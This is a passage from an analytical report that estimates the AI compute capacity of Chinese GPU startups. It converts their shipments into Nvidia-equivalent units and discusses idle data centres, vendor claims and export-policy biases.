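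Applied to 10,000 cards, using 240 TFLOPS for the C500 and the estimated 16-bit peak of 500 for the S5000, the factors give these results:

| 10,000 cards of | In units of | By 16-bit peak | Training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaX C500 | A100 | 7,700 | 4,600–6,900 | 5,400–7,700 | 5,500–8,300 |
| MetaX C500 | H100 | 2,400 | 1,500–2,200 | 1,700–2,400 | 3,300–4,900 |
| Moore Threads S5000 | A100 | 16,000 | 9,600–14,400 | 11,200–16,000 | 4,800–7,200 |
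| Moore Threads S5000 | H100 | 5,100 | 3,000–4,600 | 3,500–5,100 | 2,900–4,300 |

The S5000 provides about twice as much capacity as the C500 for training and prefill, but slightly less for decode. The two companies could therefore rank differently in a forecast of training capacity than in a forecast of how many users their cards can serve.

Moore Threads' S5000 may fall above these ranges. The company claims over 74% of a leading foreign chip's training performance. If that chip was an H100, the factor would be almost 1.5, meaning that the share of peak performance the S5000 achieves is about 50% larger than the H100's. An outside test should confirm this before anyone uses it in an estimate. Customers without help from the vendor's engineers may at first get performance below the range. In *SLAI T-Rex*, tuning made training on Huawei chips almost three times as fast as it was with the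 open-source recipe.

If the Nvidia chip trains in the FP8 number format and the Chinese card supports only BF16, the analyst should take roughly another fifth off the Chinese card's value. PyTorch measured gains of only 22 to 28% from an FP8 format on a large cluster, so halving the value would be too much.

None of these ranges accounts for time lost to failures, because nobody has published comparable failure records for a startup's chips and Nvidia's. The simplest approach is to assume both spend the same share of their time on effective training, then test how much the answer changes if they don't. If Nvidia's chips trained effectively 77% of the time, as in Beam's pretraining, and the Chinese chips 60%, the training figures would fall by a further 22%.

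### How many chips the startups have shipped

ChinaTalk's counts for the five companies run to about mid-2025. Revenue for the first half of 2026 shows how quickly they are going out of date. The revenue figures come from *“国产GPU四小龙”贴身肉搏，谁先迎来业绩兑现期？* (许梦旖, 2026), except for Iluvatar's, which the company reported itself.

| Company | Cards shipped by about mid-2025 | H100e by peak | H100e per card | Revenue, first half of 2026 (billion yuan) |
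|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 | 0.24 | 1.32 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 | 1.74 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 | 0.19 | 1.24 |

Cunningham cites about 52,000 cards for Iluvatar and more than 10,000 for Biren. These figures are close to ChinaTalk's, but both sources probably relied on the companies' own disclosures, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

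Conversion factors go out of date, as GPU counts do. ChinaTalk's average factor of 0.15 for Moore Threads suggests that most of the cards counted were older models, because the S5000's probable FP8 peak implies a factor of about 0.5. Multiplying this year's S5000 shipments by 0.15 would give only about a third of their capacity, before any discount for software.

许梦旖 also reports 2025 figures from the research firm IDC. Huawei shipped 812,000 cards, or 49.2% of the Chinese-brand total, which implies that Chinese brands shipped about 1.65 million. MetaX's 4% share would be about 66,000 cards and Iluvatar's 3% about 50,000. The list omits Moore Threads and Biren.

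The list gives Enflame a 1.7% share, or 28,000 cards on the same basis, but the company told the Shanghai exchange that it sold 66,000. That is about 1.7% of all the AI cards shipped in China, including Nvidia's, so the list probably mixes shares of two different totals. With Enflame's own number and ChinaTalk's factors, the three companies' 2025 shipments come to about 37,000 H100e, as much as ChinaTalk counts for all five companies in their whole history up to mid-2025.

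Estimating card numbers from revenue is risky because prices vary widely. Epoch AI puts the average price of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at about 58,800 yuan in 2025, while Enflame's 2025 accounts imply only about 13,000 yuan per card or module. Applying Cambricon's price to Enflame's revenue would give fewer than a quarter of the cards Enflame sold. Revenue may also include servers, whole clusters and, at Moore Threads, gaming cards.

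### Idle data centres and the share in use

A shipped card goes unused if its data centre has no customers. *Tech war* (The Star, October 2024) quoted Helen Fang of the bank HSBC as saying that some government-backed companies had built data centres that now sat idle. Many were far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream demand.

Estimates of idle capacity are high but vague. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* cites an MIT Technology Review report that China had announced more than 500 projects and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Chinese outlets said up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. In July 2025, TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* reported that many data centres ran at 20 to 30% of capacity.

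Beijing responded with a plan for a national network to sell surplus computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* names long-distance delays and mixed hardware as the main obstacles. In May 2026, The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* described many centres as still idle and blamed competition between local governments and speculative building.

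None of these reports gives a figure for the startups' chips. "Capacity" could mean filled racks, electrical power or hours of GPU time, and the idle centres may also hold Nvidia cards. Applying a 25% share in use to the Chinese chips alone would repeat the C550 mistake of discounting one side for a loss that may affect both.

The type of customer is a better guide to the share of cards in use than a national average. Tencent accounted for about 84% of Enflame's revenue in 2025, according to 许梦旖, and a large internet company has little reason to leave cards unused. Biren's customers include national computing centres and telecom operators, so more of its cards may be where demand is uncertain. Without better data, an analyst could assume that internet companies use 80 to 90% of their cards and, as a low case, that local-government centres use 20 to 30%.

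The right share also depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate of the work China's chips did last year should leave out idle cards, but an estimate of what China could do in an emergency should include them. Scattered centres with different chips would be hard to combine for one training run, but they would be more useful for inference and small experiments.

### Biases in the evidence

Companies publish MFU for the training runs that worked, so failed runs don't lower the published average. For example, according to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. If a third of attempts failed and each failure used as much machine time as a success, a cluster would deliver a third less useful compute than an estimate based only on its successful runs.

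Missing disclosures make it hard to estimate the right discount. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40% of leading models. Meituan says LongCat finished training without a rollback, but not how long the training took, how well it used the chips or how often they failed.

Old tests tend to understate a card's current speed, because software improves after publication. The C550 results date from 2025 and used outdated software, so the same card may be faster now. Nvidia's software has improved too, so the ratio between the two chips' speeds may have changed less than either speed. Cards that a vendor no longer tunes may even have become slower relative to Nvidia's.

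Peak performance figures can make a chip seem important even if hardly anyone could buy it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Biren's BR100 was allegedly the fastest chip on the market at its release. Export controls disrupted its production soon afterwards, so its speed is weak evidence of how much capacity China installed.

Vendors have a stake in the performance they claim. When Moore Threads forecast in July that its half-year revenue would more than double, it also claimed that the S5000's computing efficiency matched the top international alternatives (Cao, 2026, *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*).

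People who argue about export policy also have stakes. McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, treats Huawei's weakness as proof that they work and expects that further adjustments would make the American lead look even larger. IFP warns that the American lead in new compute for 2026 would shrink from 31 times to less than four if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced Nvidia Blackwell chip for China. Supporters of exports reply that Huawei and other Chinese companies would otherwise meet the demand, an argument that is stronger if Chinese chips are good and plentiful. Nvidia has reason to describe its Chinese rivals as strong when it seeks export licences and as weak when it seeks customers.

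A buyer may use a franker figure for private planning than any of these. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei accelerators with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs. Cunningham found the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but too favourable to Huawei for training the largest models. No comparable figure has come out for any of the five startups.
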